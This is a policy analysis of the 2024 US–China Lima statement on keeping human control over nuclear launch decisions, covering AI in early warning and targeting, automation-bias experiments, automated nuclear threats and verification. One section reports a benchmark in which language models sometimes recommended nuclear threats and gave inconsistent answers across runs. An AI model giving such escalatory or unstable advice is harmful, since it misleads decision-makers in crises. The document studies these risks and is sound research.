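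Lawfare adds a psychological version of this explanation, reactive devaluation, which is the tendency to think less of an offer simply because an adversary made it. The United States had also already promised human control, so only China would be making a new commitment, which may have made the proposal less attractive. Beijing's refusal can also be read as ordinary bargaining. If Washington badly wanted a statement that China could make without giving anything up, it made sense for Beijing to wait and see whether Washington would offer something in return. Singer reports that in 2024 the United States rejected the obvious trade, which was easier access to chips in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety.

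The evidence that secrecy explains Beijing's refusal is more circumstantial. Jenkins cited a Pentagon estimate that China would go from 500 operational warheads to 1,000 by 2030, and said the build-up raised questions about China's intentions. Beijing had not answered those questions or responded to the proposal on launch notifications, which would have required it to share information about its missiles. A statement about human control would reveal no secrets itself, but it would invite questions about how warnings reach Xi and what software handles them, and China was still building its early-warning system. The absence of a Chinese military body in Geneva fits this explanation, though the Americans did not list one either.

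China's dislike of US-led forums could explain why it stayed out of the 2023 declaration. Zhao told Breaking Defense that Beijing was trying to counterbalance American efforts to set the rules, and that it often resists endorsing "responsible" practices because it considers the word politically loaded. In Geneva, the Chinese side wanted the United Nations in charge. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) lists the UN's role among the two countries' standing disagreements.

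China's behaviour was not entirely consistent with this. It had endorsed a mild call to action at the Hague summit in 2023, and in March 2024 it co-sponsored a US-led General Assembly resolution on AI. In late 2023 it had also abstained on a UN resolution about autonomous weapons, which Austria, not the United States, had introduced and which passed by 164 votes to five. Zhao thought China abstained because it did not want the General Assembly to have a larger role in military AI. It preferred a group of government experts in Geneva that works by consensus, where China can block whatever it dislikes. A wish to control the text seems to explain more of this record than hostility to American sponsorship. But neither explains much about the private talks between Sullivan and Wang Yi, where any text would have needed China's consent.

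Taiwan is the only reason Beijing gave publicly, and it cited Taiwan for suspending the arms control talks, not for declining the promise on AI. The timing also fits this explanation poorly. Before the July announcement, China had already avoided the subject at Woodside and had spent months turning down a second arms control meeting. A few weeks after the announcement, it agreed in principle to more AI talks. Taiwan may well have made concessions to Washington harder to defend in Beijing, but there is no direct evidence that it delayed the promise on AI.

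Beijing may also have felt no hurry. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Xi and Wang Yi seemed convinced that the two countries needed to cooperate on AI, but that "their level of urgency was considerably lower than ours". Chhabra said American officials sometimes heard that the West "can afford to be worried about risk and safety" while China would concentrate on putting AI to use. That attitude is a good explanation for the cool reception in Geneva, where the Americans wanted to discuss the dangers of the most advanced models. It is less convincing on the nuclear question, because a country can worry about a faulty launch computer without believing in runaway AI. Campbell had the impression that the Chinese did take that problem seriously.

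Russia may also have made China reluctant. Sullivan writes that Moscow had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, and that for Beijing even to hold talks with Washington on AI and nuclear security would "open daylight between Russia and China". The two countries were drawing closer at the time, and two days after the Geneva talks Vladimir Putin and Xi met in China and agreed to deepen their partnership. Sullivan is the only one of these sources to give Russia as a reason, and he offers no details of what the Russians said to the Chinese. If he is right, China could lose some goodwill in Moscow by agreeing to the sentence, even if it didn't have to change its nuclear forces.

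## November 2024: the statement in Lima

Biden and Xi met again on the afternoon of 16 November 2024, eleven days after Donald Trump won the US presidential election and nine weeks before Biden was due to leave office. The meeting took place at Xi's hotel in Lima, alongside a summit of Pacific governments. Expectations were modest, according to the US Institute of Peace (USIP). NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that the meeting lasted 90 minutes and produced a sentence about nuclear weapons that China had never endorsed before.

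The two leaders are unlikely to have "hashed out the agreement" in those 90 minutes, as Nover writes they did. Sullivan has said the negotiations took more than a year and, in an interview for PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026), "nearly a year". The published texts also read as if officials had settled the wording beforehand.

### Four versions of one sentence

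The White House readout and the first Chinese readout, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), both contain the phrase "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Biden and Xi "affirmed" that need in the American text and "stressed" it in the Chinese one.

The Chinese-language readout, as the Xinhua journalists Han and Yang transmitted it, has no separate verb corresponding to "stressed" or "affirmed", so the difference between them is weak evidence of a change in position, even though "affirmed" sounds a little more like a commitment. The nuclear clause (应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, roughly "should keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control") ends a long sentence about AI governance. "Stressed" seems to be the translator's choice, and the ministry itself wrote "affirmed" a few hours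 later.

*An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a fuller summary by the spokesperson of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is closer to the White House text than the first Chinese readout was. The White House paragraph on AI starts with the risks and safety of AI systems and international cooperation, then affirms human control over nuclear launch decisions, and ends with a sentence on developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The first Chinese readout includes the cooperation and the nuclear sentence but omits risks, safety and military AI. The spokesperson's summary includes all the missing parts and lists them among the "common understandings" the two presidents reached.

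It isn't clear why the ministry left out military AI the first time. It is unlikely to have objected to the wording, which is close to China's own. China's *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, a paper on military AI for the United Nations, cites a 2023 initiative in which the government urged all countries, and major powers above all, to take a "prudent and responsible" attitude (慎重负责) to the technology. Beijing may therefore have got a phrase of its own into the American readout. Perhaps the first Chinese version was simply a shorter summary of this part of the talks, though it covers Xi's other remarks at great length.

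Neither government's sentence on nuclear weapons mentions AI, but a report by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, does. *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), a two-sentence report on the Chinese government's English website, says the leaders stressed the need for "human control, instead of AI, over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The added words suggest that Chinese state media understood the sentence as American officials did, but they are a news agency's interpretation and appear in neither of the ministry's texts.

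The two readouts often differ on other subjects. In the Chinese one, Biden tells Xi that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence" and does not seek a new Cold War. The White House version has neither remark. Each government usually reports only the parts of a conversation it likes, so thirteen identical words are good evidence that officials agreed on them in advance.

### Sullivan's briefing

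Sullivan (2024), in *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, gave the American interpretation the same day. He called the sentence an important step and said the two countries had never made such a statement together. When a journalist asked how imminent the threat was, Sullivan replied that he did not believe there was an imminent risk and was not suggesting that anyone had been about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. US government publications on China at the time gave no sign of an imminent risk either. Michael Sheridan, a biographer of Xi who writes for CEPA, a think tank on European security, notes that the Defense Intelligence Agency had reported on China's nuclear forces in October without mentioning AI.

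Sullivan saw a more general danger, a "long-term strategic risk" that two countries with nuclear weapons and advanced AI would be unable to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything in those spaces". On this account, the fact that the two presidents had agreed mattered more than what they had ruled out. He also said that the statement reflected how the two countries could manage risk in vital areas "even with competition" between them. The optimistic reading of Lima therefore dates from the day of the meeting and came from Sullivan, who had strong reason to want it believed.

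"You need to start somewhere", he said, and a simple principle was a good place to begin work on both nuclear risk and AI safety. Asked whether he meant arms control, he said that arms control concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, while nuclear risk reduction covers all the practices that help avoid mistakes and miscalculation. He added that he wasn't predicting any further steps, because China would decide whether to take them.

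When a journalist asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement on AI, he answered, "No, obviously not." He expected some of the Biden administration's work to continue in the natural course of things, but he did not say that the agreement would.

Sullivan avoided explaining why Beijing had changed its position. Two months earlier, Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling* (2024) and other press reports had presented China's absence from the Seoul blueprint as the rejection of a ban, and a journalist asked what had happened since. Sullivan said he couldn't speak to China's decision-making and told reporters to ask the Chinese. Pressed again, he said only that there had been no agreement at Woodside and there was one now, adding, "I'll leave it to you to fill in the gaps."

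### What kind of promise it was

Sullivan told the reporters that the White House readout would describe the sentence as an agreement, but that readout does not contain the word "agreed". The first Chinese readout does, where the presidents agree to keep up communication and to coordinate economic policy more closely, but not in connection with nuclear weapons. The difference between affirming and agreeing is small, but a president who affirms a need is saying what ought to happen without promising to do it. Sullivan's later descriptions vary in the same way. In his essay on AI risk, he writes that both countries "believe in" human control. In the PBS interview, he goes further and says they agreed, as a matter of policy, to ensure that the decision never passed to an AI.

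The two governments made parallel political statements that had no legal force and included no signatures, definitions or means of verification. Each side issued its own text, so there is no authoritative version if the Chinese and the English differ. Trump could abandon the statement by never repeating it, whereas a president who wants to leave a treaty normally has to announce a withdrawal.

The two governments also assigned no one to follow up on the statement. At the same meeting, both sides welcomed the return of regular defence policy talks, meetings on safety at sea and calls between regional commanders, and the presidents affirmed that these should continue. But they did not assign the nuclear statement to any of these channels, and neither readout gives a date for the second round of AI talks that Sullivan and Wang Yi had agreed on in August. VOV World (2024), a Vietnamese broadcaster,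 reported that it was unclear whether the statement would lead to further talks or action. Almost a year later, Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, described both governments as still opaque about what AI does in their nuclear command systems.

Chinese spokesmen did not promote the sentence in the following days. Neither the reporters nor Lin mentioned it in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 18, 2024* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). The defence ministry's spokesman had a better opportunity ten days later, when a journalist asked about military relations with the United States in light of the Lima meeting. In *Regular Press Conference of the Ministry of National Defense on November 28*, Wu (2024) expressed general hopes for mutual trust and told Washington to take a "positive and rational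 view" of China's military growth, but did not mention nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence of indifference, because the question was broad and the answer came from a spokesman. Still, the armed forces, which would have to carry out the promise, passed up an early chance to endorse it.

### The rest of the agenda

Biden and Xi quarreled for much of the meeting, partly about AI. Xi criticized American export controls in his opening remarks, while journalists were still in the room. He said that "small yard, high fences" was not something a major country should pursue, as recorded in Biden's *Remarks in a Meeting With President Xi Jinping of China* (2024). The phrase is the Biden administration's own name for its policy of very strictly restricting a small number of technologies, above all advanced chips and the machines that make them. According to Sullivan, Biden defended the policy to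 Xi just as openly, and the White House would urge Trump's team to keep it.

Xi also named four "red lines" that the United States must not challenge: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political path and system, and its right to development. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, thought this was the first time a Chinese president had raised the list with an American one, though the Chinese spokesperson dates it to the two presidents' 2022 meeting in Bali. The fourth item matters most here because the spokesperson's overview places Xi's defence of that right under American "suppression" of Chinese trade and technology. Xi therefore affirmed a principle about AI and nuclear weapons, a small part of AI policy, while treating the chips needed for advanced AI as part of a dispute over China's core interests.

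Biden and Xi made no progress on their other disputes. Xi responded to Biden's complaints about Taiwan by denouncing its president, Lai Ching-te, by name and asking the United States to oppose independence "unequivocally" and support reunification. Biden urged Xi to use his influence to keep more North Korean troops out of the war in Ukraine. According to the Chinese readout, Xi called China's conduct over Ukraine "fair and square". When Biden raised cyberattacks, including a recent hack of American telecommunications companies, Xi said there was no evidence for the charge.

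The Lima meeting did little to improve relations between the two defence ministries either. The American and Chinese defence ministers both attended a regional meeting in Laos within the week but did not hold talks with each other. China blamed the United States entirely, and Wu said a meeting needed "a favorable atmosphere". Sheridan calls the lack of a meeting a snub over Taiwan.

### Why China agreed

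Neither of the Chinese ministry's texts gives a reason for the change since Seoul. Every explanation is an inference from timing, setting or wording, and some are much better than others.

The simplest explanation is that Xi gave Biden a farewell present. The mood partly supports this, as Sullivan said that the two men put their notes aside at the end and looked back on more than a decade of dealing with each other. The spokesperson's remark that Xi met Biden "upon request" also makes the meeting sound like a favour. Yet the Lowy Institute found much of the Chinese readout "strikingly negative", which doesn't fit well with a gift. The institute also suggests that the ministry may have shown its reluctance by leaving the nuclear line to the last sentence of the main text. That is weak evidence, because the readout covers Xi's remarks first, then Biden's, then the points they shared, and AI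 happens to be the last of those.

Others thought Xi was really addressing Trump. There is plenty of evidence that he had Trump in mind, but none of it concerns the nuclear sentence. He publicly offered to work with the new administration, and Semafor quotes CNN's judgement that China was "now looking past Biden toward his successor". The Lowy Institute reads Xi's complaint about a United States that "always says one thing but does another" as a warning to the incoming president. Sullivan, however, described Xi's call for Washington to make the "wise choice" as a standard Chinese formula. Xi left the nuclear sentence out of his public remarks, and a government that wanted Trump to notice it would probably have repeated it afterwards.

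Biden's coming departure may also have made Beijing more willing to agree. Beijing may have feared that the promise would invite questions about its nuclear forces, and an administration with nine weeks left could not press those questions for long. This would explain why Beijing waited until November, but no source confirms it.

The setting probably made some difference. Treating each other as equals was one of the seven lessons Xi drew from the previous four years, and both governments noted in their readouts, just before the nuclear sentence, that each country had co-sponsored the other's UN resolution on AI. In Seoul, China would have been one of some 60 governments endorsing a long common document, whereas in Lima it was one of two, it published its own version, and the neighbouring sentence on military AI used language it already favoured. This helps explain why Beijing could accept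 in Lima something close to what it had avoided in Seoul. It can't explain the delay, though, because the two presidents had also met bilaterally at Woodside, and China made no such statement there. The co-sponsorship at the UN came after Woodside, so it may have helped, but neither government has said so.

The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a secretive government would find it much easier to accept than the broader clause in the Seoul blueprint. The narrow wording was probably necessary, but it was not enough by itself, since Dean's public appeal in May had been just as narrow and China had not taken it up in the six months before Lima.

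Sheridan's explanation is instead that Vladimir Putin's talk of using nuclear weapons had rattled the Chinese leadership. He points out that Xi responded when Biden telephoned in late 2022 to ask him to warn Putin against using one in Ukraine, and that in May 2024 China made sure its joint communiqué with Russia repeated the 2022 statement that a nuclear war must never be fought. But fear of Putin's threats is a reason to want restraint from human leaders, and it is hard to see why it would make Xi more interested in a statement about computers. Sheridan has no Chinese source who makes the connection.

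Beijing may never have changed its mind about the principle. If Zhao was right that the leadership's difficulty was political, Chinese officials may have kept negotiating until the sentence was narrow enough and the occasion suited them. The last summit with an administration that badly wanted the sentence would have given them a deadline. Sullivan came close to this view in the PBS interview, where he called the agreement "relatively low hanging fruit", a description he had rejected in his essay.

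## What the statement rules out and what each side gave up

The Lima sentence covers one of the five steps between a warning and a launch, the decision itself. The American promise of 2022 also reaches the steps on either side, because it keeps a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. On an ordinary reading, the two compare like this:

| Step | Does Lima (2024) cover it? | Does the US promise (2022) cover it? | What Lima still lets a machine do |
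|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | No | Yes, if "critical" | Sort sensor data and raise the alarm |
| Assessment | No | Yes, if "critical" | Estimate whether the attack is real |
| Advice | No | Yes, if "critical" | Pick targets, draft options and rank them |
| Decision | Yes | Yes, since it assumes that the president decides | Nothing that takes control away from a person |
| Execution | Probably not | Yes, if "critical" | Write and send the order, perhaps even fire the missiles |

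The Lima sentence and the Department of Defense's 2022 promise differ most over execution. Once a leader has ordered a strike, a human has made the decision and the Lima sentence no longer applies. A government could replace its launch crews with software that receives the order and fires the missiles without breaking that commitment. Under the 2022 wording, the Pentagon would have to argue, implausibly, that turning the launch keys isn't a critical action. The 2022 promise also covers decisions to "terminate" the use of nuclear weapons, which the Lima sentence leaves out. A president who wants to stop after a first exchange has to know what has happened and get orders through, and faulty software could prevent either.

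The Lima statement rules out a machine that launches when no leader has decided to. It is less clear whether it rules out a system like Perimeter, since a lawyer could argue that the leaders made their decision when they switched it on. But they would not have known then whether an attack was coming, and once dead they could not have changed their minds, so it seems a stretch to call this control. A launch countdown that a president can cancel is harder to judge, because some people would count a veto as control.

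Neither government has settled these questions in public. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study for the Stockholm institute SIPRI, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found broad agreement that humans should keep control of nuclear decisions but no shared definition of control. One country may take it to mean a human in the loop, another a human on the loop. States also have not worked out which actions are "critical to informing and executing" a decision. "Nuclear command and control" has no common meaning either, since the Chinese term refers mainly to the software of technical command systems, while the American one covers everything from surveillance to managing the forces.

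Officials from countries without nuclear weapons raised a different objection in closed meetings, according to Su and colleagues. They worried that a promise of human control might make it seem legitimate for humans to use nuclear weapons. Their doubts led Washington to drop the nuclear clause from its 2023 declaration, which supplies some of what Bonnie Jenkins left unsaid at the time. The Lima sentence is open to the same objection, because a president who orders a first strike complies with it fully.

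### What AI may do before and after the decision

Early warning is the most obvious place for AI, because there is too much data for people to read. Software that recognises a launch sooner could give leaders more time, and optimists cited by Schwartz and Horowitz hope it would also reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. China is building up satellites, over-the-horizon radars and radars meant to detect stealth aircraft. Analysts think all of these send data to the armed forces' joint theatre command posts. Several nuclear states have looked into using AI for early warning, but Su and colleagues found nothing that directly connects AI with China's new network.

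The clearest American plan for assessment is the Pentagon's programme to link the command systems of all its services. Fujimoto and Benz list nuclear command and control as the fourth of its five priorities. The officers who judge whether a nuclear attack is real may therefore rely on information that AI has helped to assemble, though this does not show that a model will make the judgement itself. The work may be less advanced than the plan suggests, since in 2025 Congress's auditors were still telling the Pentagon to develop a framework for guiding its investments and measuring progress.

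AI already gives advice in conventional war. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, American software that combines data from many sources and helps to identify targets. Twenty people in one army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the invasion of Iraq. In the war against Iran, the US Central Command reportedly used Maven to bring information to senior commanders in minutes, which had once taken hours or days. Maven is not a nuclear system, but regional commands such as Central Command also help to nominate and select targets for American nuclear weapons. Officers who get used to such a tool for conventional targeting will probably want it for nuclear targeting too.

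The Lima sentence permits the use of AI for targeting, which ought to worry Beijing more than any other part of the problem. The United States, Britain and Australia planned a test of AI that searches sonar data for Chinese submarines. China has photographed the American naval base at Norfolk with a radar satellite that reportedly carries AI processors for recognising targets. Scholars at Tsinghua University wrote as early as 2018 that China and Russia increasingly feared American technology for tracking mobile missile launchers. A country that can find a rival's submarines and launchers can threaten the rival's ability to retaliate without automating a launch decision.

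Much less is public about message handling. Su and colleagues list communications among the existing and potential uses of AI in nuclear command. The Lima wording would not stop either country from letting software choose routes for launch orders, check their codes or decide which messages an officer sees first. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are all racing to put AI into their nuclear command systems. Published plans offer some support for this claim about the United States, but the public evidence about China is thinner than the claim suggests.

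### How a leader can decide and still not be in control

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead an officer to miss an attack because the computer raised no alarm, or to report an attack that isn't happening because the computer raised a false alarm. In 2003 the Patriot air defence system misidentified aircraft in two accidents that killed three people. The accidents happened partly because crews had learned to leave the automatic settings on. People can also wrongly reject a machine's output. When the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, did not believe it.

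*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this in a military setting. The experimenters asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten pictures, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the plane hidden. Except in some rounds without advice, an adviser then offered an opinion, and respondents could keep or change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in training, and they decided at random whether its advice was right.

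They changed it 23 per cent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the people who knew least about AI switched 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent of those with a moderate background and 16 per cent of those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the machine. People also switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Respondents were more willing to follow the AI than the human when both advisers were still in training, but slightly preferred the human when both had been extensively tested.

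These figures measure how often people changed their minds, which is not quite the same as bias. Respondents averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so some of the switching was sensible.

Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring the bias itself. They gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with the 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to find the right answer, these civilians followed wrong advice from the AI in 9 per cent of trials. Across all rounds with advice, the cadets changed their answers 14 per cent of the time, against 23 per cent for the civilians. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when the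 adviser had been extensively tested, while testing made little difference to the civilians.

Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain this, though they say they cannot prove it. There is a simpler possibility. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52 per cent, and Horowitz and Kahn had already found that people who do better in practice switch less. The cadets may just have been better at recognising planes. That would be bad news for nuclear warning, because nobody has ever had the chance to become good at recognising a real nuclear attack. (Horowitz is an author of both experiments and of the study of automated threats discussed below, so this is a small literature.)

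Kahn and colleagues cite an older finding that is more worrying than their own. People make more of these errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A warning system that has correctly reported "no attack" every day for thirty years is about as accurate as a machine can get, so the officers using it will have good reason to believe it when it is wrong.

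None of these experiments involved a president, and a decision about a picture of a plane is very different from a decision to launch nuclear weapons. The stakes might make a leader much more suspicious of the machine, or more afraid of ignoring it.

A lack of time makes all of this worse. In May 2025 India fired cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one of its strikes was on an air base near the centres that control Pakistan's nuclear weapons. An adviser to the Pakistani prime minister said afterwards that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead, which is too little time to weigh conflicting evidence. The United States and China are much further apart, though the United States has bases in Asia that are closer to China. Su and colleagues note that faster detection with AI could give leaders more time to respond, while Kimball expects AI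 to speed up the fighting and leave them less. Both can probably happen, depending on whether a government uses the time it saves to think or to launch sooner.

Bad data is harder to guard against, because it can mislead both the person and the machine. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, its operators fed it selected data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggressiveness, and its results contributed to the nuclear scare of 1983. Soviet leaders would still have been in full control of any decision they based on it. Modern systems are also vulnerable to bad data, because there have been too few nuclear crises to train a model on and an enemy could corrupt the training data.

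AI could also weaken the American practice of checking satellite data against radar. If a single model combines both streams into one estimate, a fault in the model can affect everything the officers see, and they may still think they have two independent sources.

### Asking language models about nuclear crises

A language model may also give different advice if someone asks again. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by a Washington think tank and the company Scale AI, tested this. Two specialists in international security wrote 151 scenarios. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state has to choose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The other 75 are about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country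 the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each prompt to eight American and Chinese models five times, in a new random order each time, and collected about 380,000 answers.

In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers in which a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2 per cent or more of its answers, and Claude never did.

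The models were also inconsistent. They gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts, with rates from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. For 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A president's staff would normally see one answer, and might not know that the next would have been different. Consistency does not guarantee restraint either, because Gemini was the most consistent model and chose nuclear use most often.

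The country a model advised affected its choices more than the added pressure did. Averaged over all models, the share of nuclear options was 31 per cent when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States, in otherwise identical situations. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the share significantly for three models, by up to 8 points. Some of the gap between countries may be reasonable, since their nuclear doctrines differ. In a smaller set of answers that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of no first use.

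Jensen and colleagues are careful about what this proves. They have no correct answers to compare with and no human experts who took the same test, so nobody knows whether generals would agree with one another more often. Multiple choice also leaves out most of what diplomats do. When allowed to reject all the options, the models did so in 19 per cent of a small sample of crisis answers, usually to combine options or attach conditions. And a military would presumably modify an ordinary commercial model before using it. The results are still a good reason to test any such adviser many times before showing its output to anyone with launch authority, which the Lima sentence does not require.

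### What the promise cost Washington and Beijing

Washington gave up almost nothing by making the promise. The 2022 review had already committed the United States to more than the Lima sentence asks, and the White House had put a similar rule into its memorandum on AI three weeks before the meeting. According to the same review, American forces could survive a first attack, and the president would have time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios. A government that believes this has little use for an automatic launch. If Washington conceded anything, it was in the wording, because it was now celebrating a promise that covered only one of the steps it had once asked other countries to cover.

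Beijing had made no such promise before, but at first sight it seems to have given up as little as Washington did. China's policy of no first use lets it wait, in principle, for an attack to land before it responds, and the Communist Party controls its missiles so closely that it is unlikely to let a computer decide when to launch them.

Both of these points are weaker than they look. A machine that only retaliates, as Perimeter was meant to, would not violate a policy of no first use. Central control leaves China open to decapitation, the danger that led Soviet designers to create Perimeter. The Party could deal with this by giving authority to officers in the field, which it would presumably hate, or by building an automatic system. Submarines and mobile missiles don't solve the problem unless somebody is left to give the order. China therefore had a better theoretical reason to want an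 automatic system than the United States did, although there is no evidence that it was building one.

American officials say that China may also be moving towards a posture of launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the enemy's warheads arrive. Their evidence includes China's many new missile silos. These officials have an interest in making China look threatening, but Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of the Chinese missile force, also said in 2020 that the country could react "within a few minutes" and retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. He was not speaking for the government, and he may have been boasting. The new radars and satellites would make such a posture practical, though China would want them for other reasons too.

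The United States keeps the same option but calls it "launch under attack". Su and colleagues point out that this name is misleading, because the United States would also launch its missiles before anything had exploded.

If China does adopt launch on warning, Xi will have only minutes to decide, and the promise will constrain China somewhat more. Even then, China would be giving up only the automation of the launch decision itself, the last and most dangerous step. It could still automate detecting the attack, estimating its size and preparing the response, and leave Xi to authorize the launch. On the public evidence, Beijing had no known plan to use the option it gave up, though it might one day have wanted it.

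### The value of a threat that nobody can call off

The best argument that the two governments gave up something real comes from Schwartz and Horowitz, who theorize that an automated threat is more believable because no human can lose his nerve. Their three British experiments suggest how large that advantage might be.

All the participants read a story set in 2030, after the invasion of Estonia, in which Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. They first read a vague version of the warning, then an explicit one in which Russia would respond to their use by immediately launching at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries. Putin kept the launch decision in one variant, while in the other he had handed it to an AI system that would launch as soon as Russian sensors detected the missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence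 confirmed that this system was on.

The first experiment, with 800 members of the public in September 2023, produced the largest effects. People who read about the automated system put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide, and the chance of an accidental launch 13 points higher. Of those who read about the automated system, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 per cent of the other group.

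This version stated that a computer, not Putin, would have the final word, which may have made the difference seem starker than it would in reality. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for the second experiment, with about 1,060 people in February 2024. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on whether they wanted to back down.

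In October 2024, a month before the Lima meeting, Schwartz and Horowitz gave 117 members of parliament both variants of the milder version. The MPs estimated the chance of a nuclear strike at 39.1 per cent with the machine in charge and 38.5 per cent with Putin in charge, effectively the same. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, though on the full seven-point scale the effect was only 0.18 of a point. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought it easier to explain to voters why they had given in.

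The public found the automated threat more believable but, in the second experiment, did not clearly give way to it, while the MPs gave way a little without finding it more believable. If the theory were right, believing the threat and giving way to it should go together. Each result could be explained separately, but the pattern also looks a bit like noise around a small effect. The experiment also favored the theory because intelligence agencies in the scenario confirmed that the machine was on. In a real crisis, the other side would have to wonder whether it was a bluff.

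If the effect is real after all, it would matter most to a country that wants to threaten nuclear use in a conventional war, like Russia in the story. That describes the United States better than China. Washington rejected a no-first-use policy in 2022 as too risky, partly because some of its allies are vulnerable to non-nuclear attack. It has also struggled since the Cold War to convince people that it would risk its own cities to defend its allies' cities. A threat that nobody could call off would make that commitment more believable. But Washington had already given up this advantage in 2022, without getting anything from China in return.

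For China, the advantage would be smaller if its no-first-use pledge is sincere, because a promise to retaliate after a nuclear attack is believable enough without automation. Schwartz and Horowitz also cite Tong Zhao's research on Chinese opinion, which found a mainstream view that Russia's mostly vague nuclear signals have been enough to hold the West back in Ukraine. Beijing may have concluded that it did not need more explicit threats, let alone automatic ones. The Pentagon is less trusting of China's pledge, and predicted in its 2022 review that a larger arsenal might allow China to try "nuclear coercion and limited nuclear first use". A government with such plans might have found an automated threat useful in a war over Taiwan.

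A threat to launch nuclear weapons automatically works only if the enemy knows about it, so a government that has publicly promised human control would have to break that promise openly to make one. This gives the Lima statement a little force even without inspections. It does not deter a government from building a secret system in the same way. A secret system would not make the government's threats more credible, but it might still appeal to leaders who fear a surprise attack.

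### Why the promise is so hard to check

Arms control inspectors usually count or measure physical things. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors had to tell the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, which was still legal and looked the same from the outside. Experts solved this with a detector that picked up the different neutron patterns from the two missiles' warheads. Satellites can also count silos. But neither a satellite nor a neutron detector could detect whether a person or a program decides to launch.

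An inspector would therefore have to see the software, and no government would allow that because the code would show a rival how to disable the system. In war games that Schwartz and Horowitz describe, officers, officials and academics from several countries played a crisis in which some groups knew of a weakness in the enemy's nuclear command network. Many exploited it, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that could do so went on to launch a nuclear attack. Letting a rival read a country's launch software might therefore make war more likely, even if the software complied with the statement.

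Inspection would do little to verify human control. Engineers could install different software the day after the visit. Inspectors could read a simple launch rule if they found one, but a learned model contains no such rule, and researchers who study the insides of these models cannot yet give proof that all experts would accept. Inspectors also could not tell from any code whether the officer in front of the screen thinks for himself or agrees with whatever it shows.

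Existing proposals are for weaker checks. The least intrusive is for each country to review its own nuclear systems. In its defence law for 2022, Congress ordered an independent review of the safety and reliability of American nuclear weapons and their command systems, and NTI, an American group that works on nuclear dangers, published a call for other nuclear states to do the same. Su and colleagues want such reviews to include failures of AI models. These reviews can find faults and require no foreign visitors, but a rival has to take the results on trust.

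Kimball would go further by having military officials report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations and independent auditors check their practices. He also suggests technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic blocks in command systems that would stop AI from taking steps towards nuclear escalation. Reports would at least give the other side something to compare with its own intelligence. Secrecy would be an obstacle to audits too, and Kimball does not explain who would be independent enough to conduct them yet still be trusted with access.

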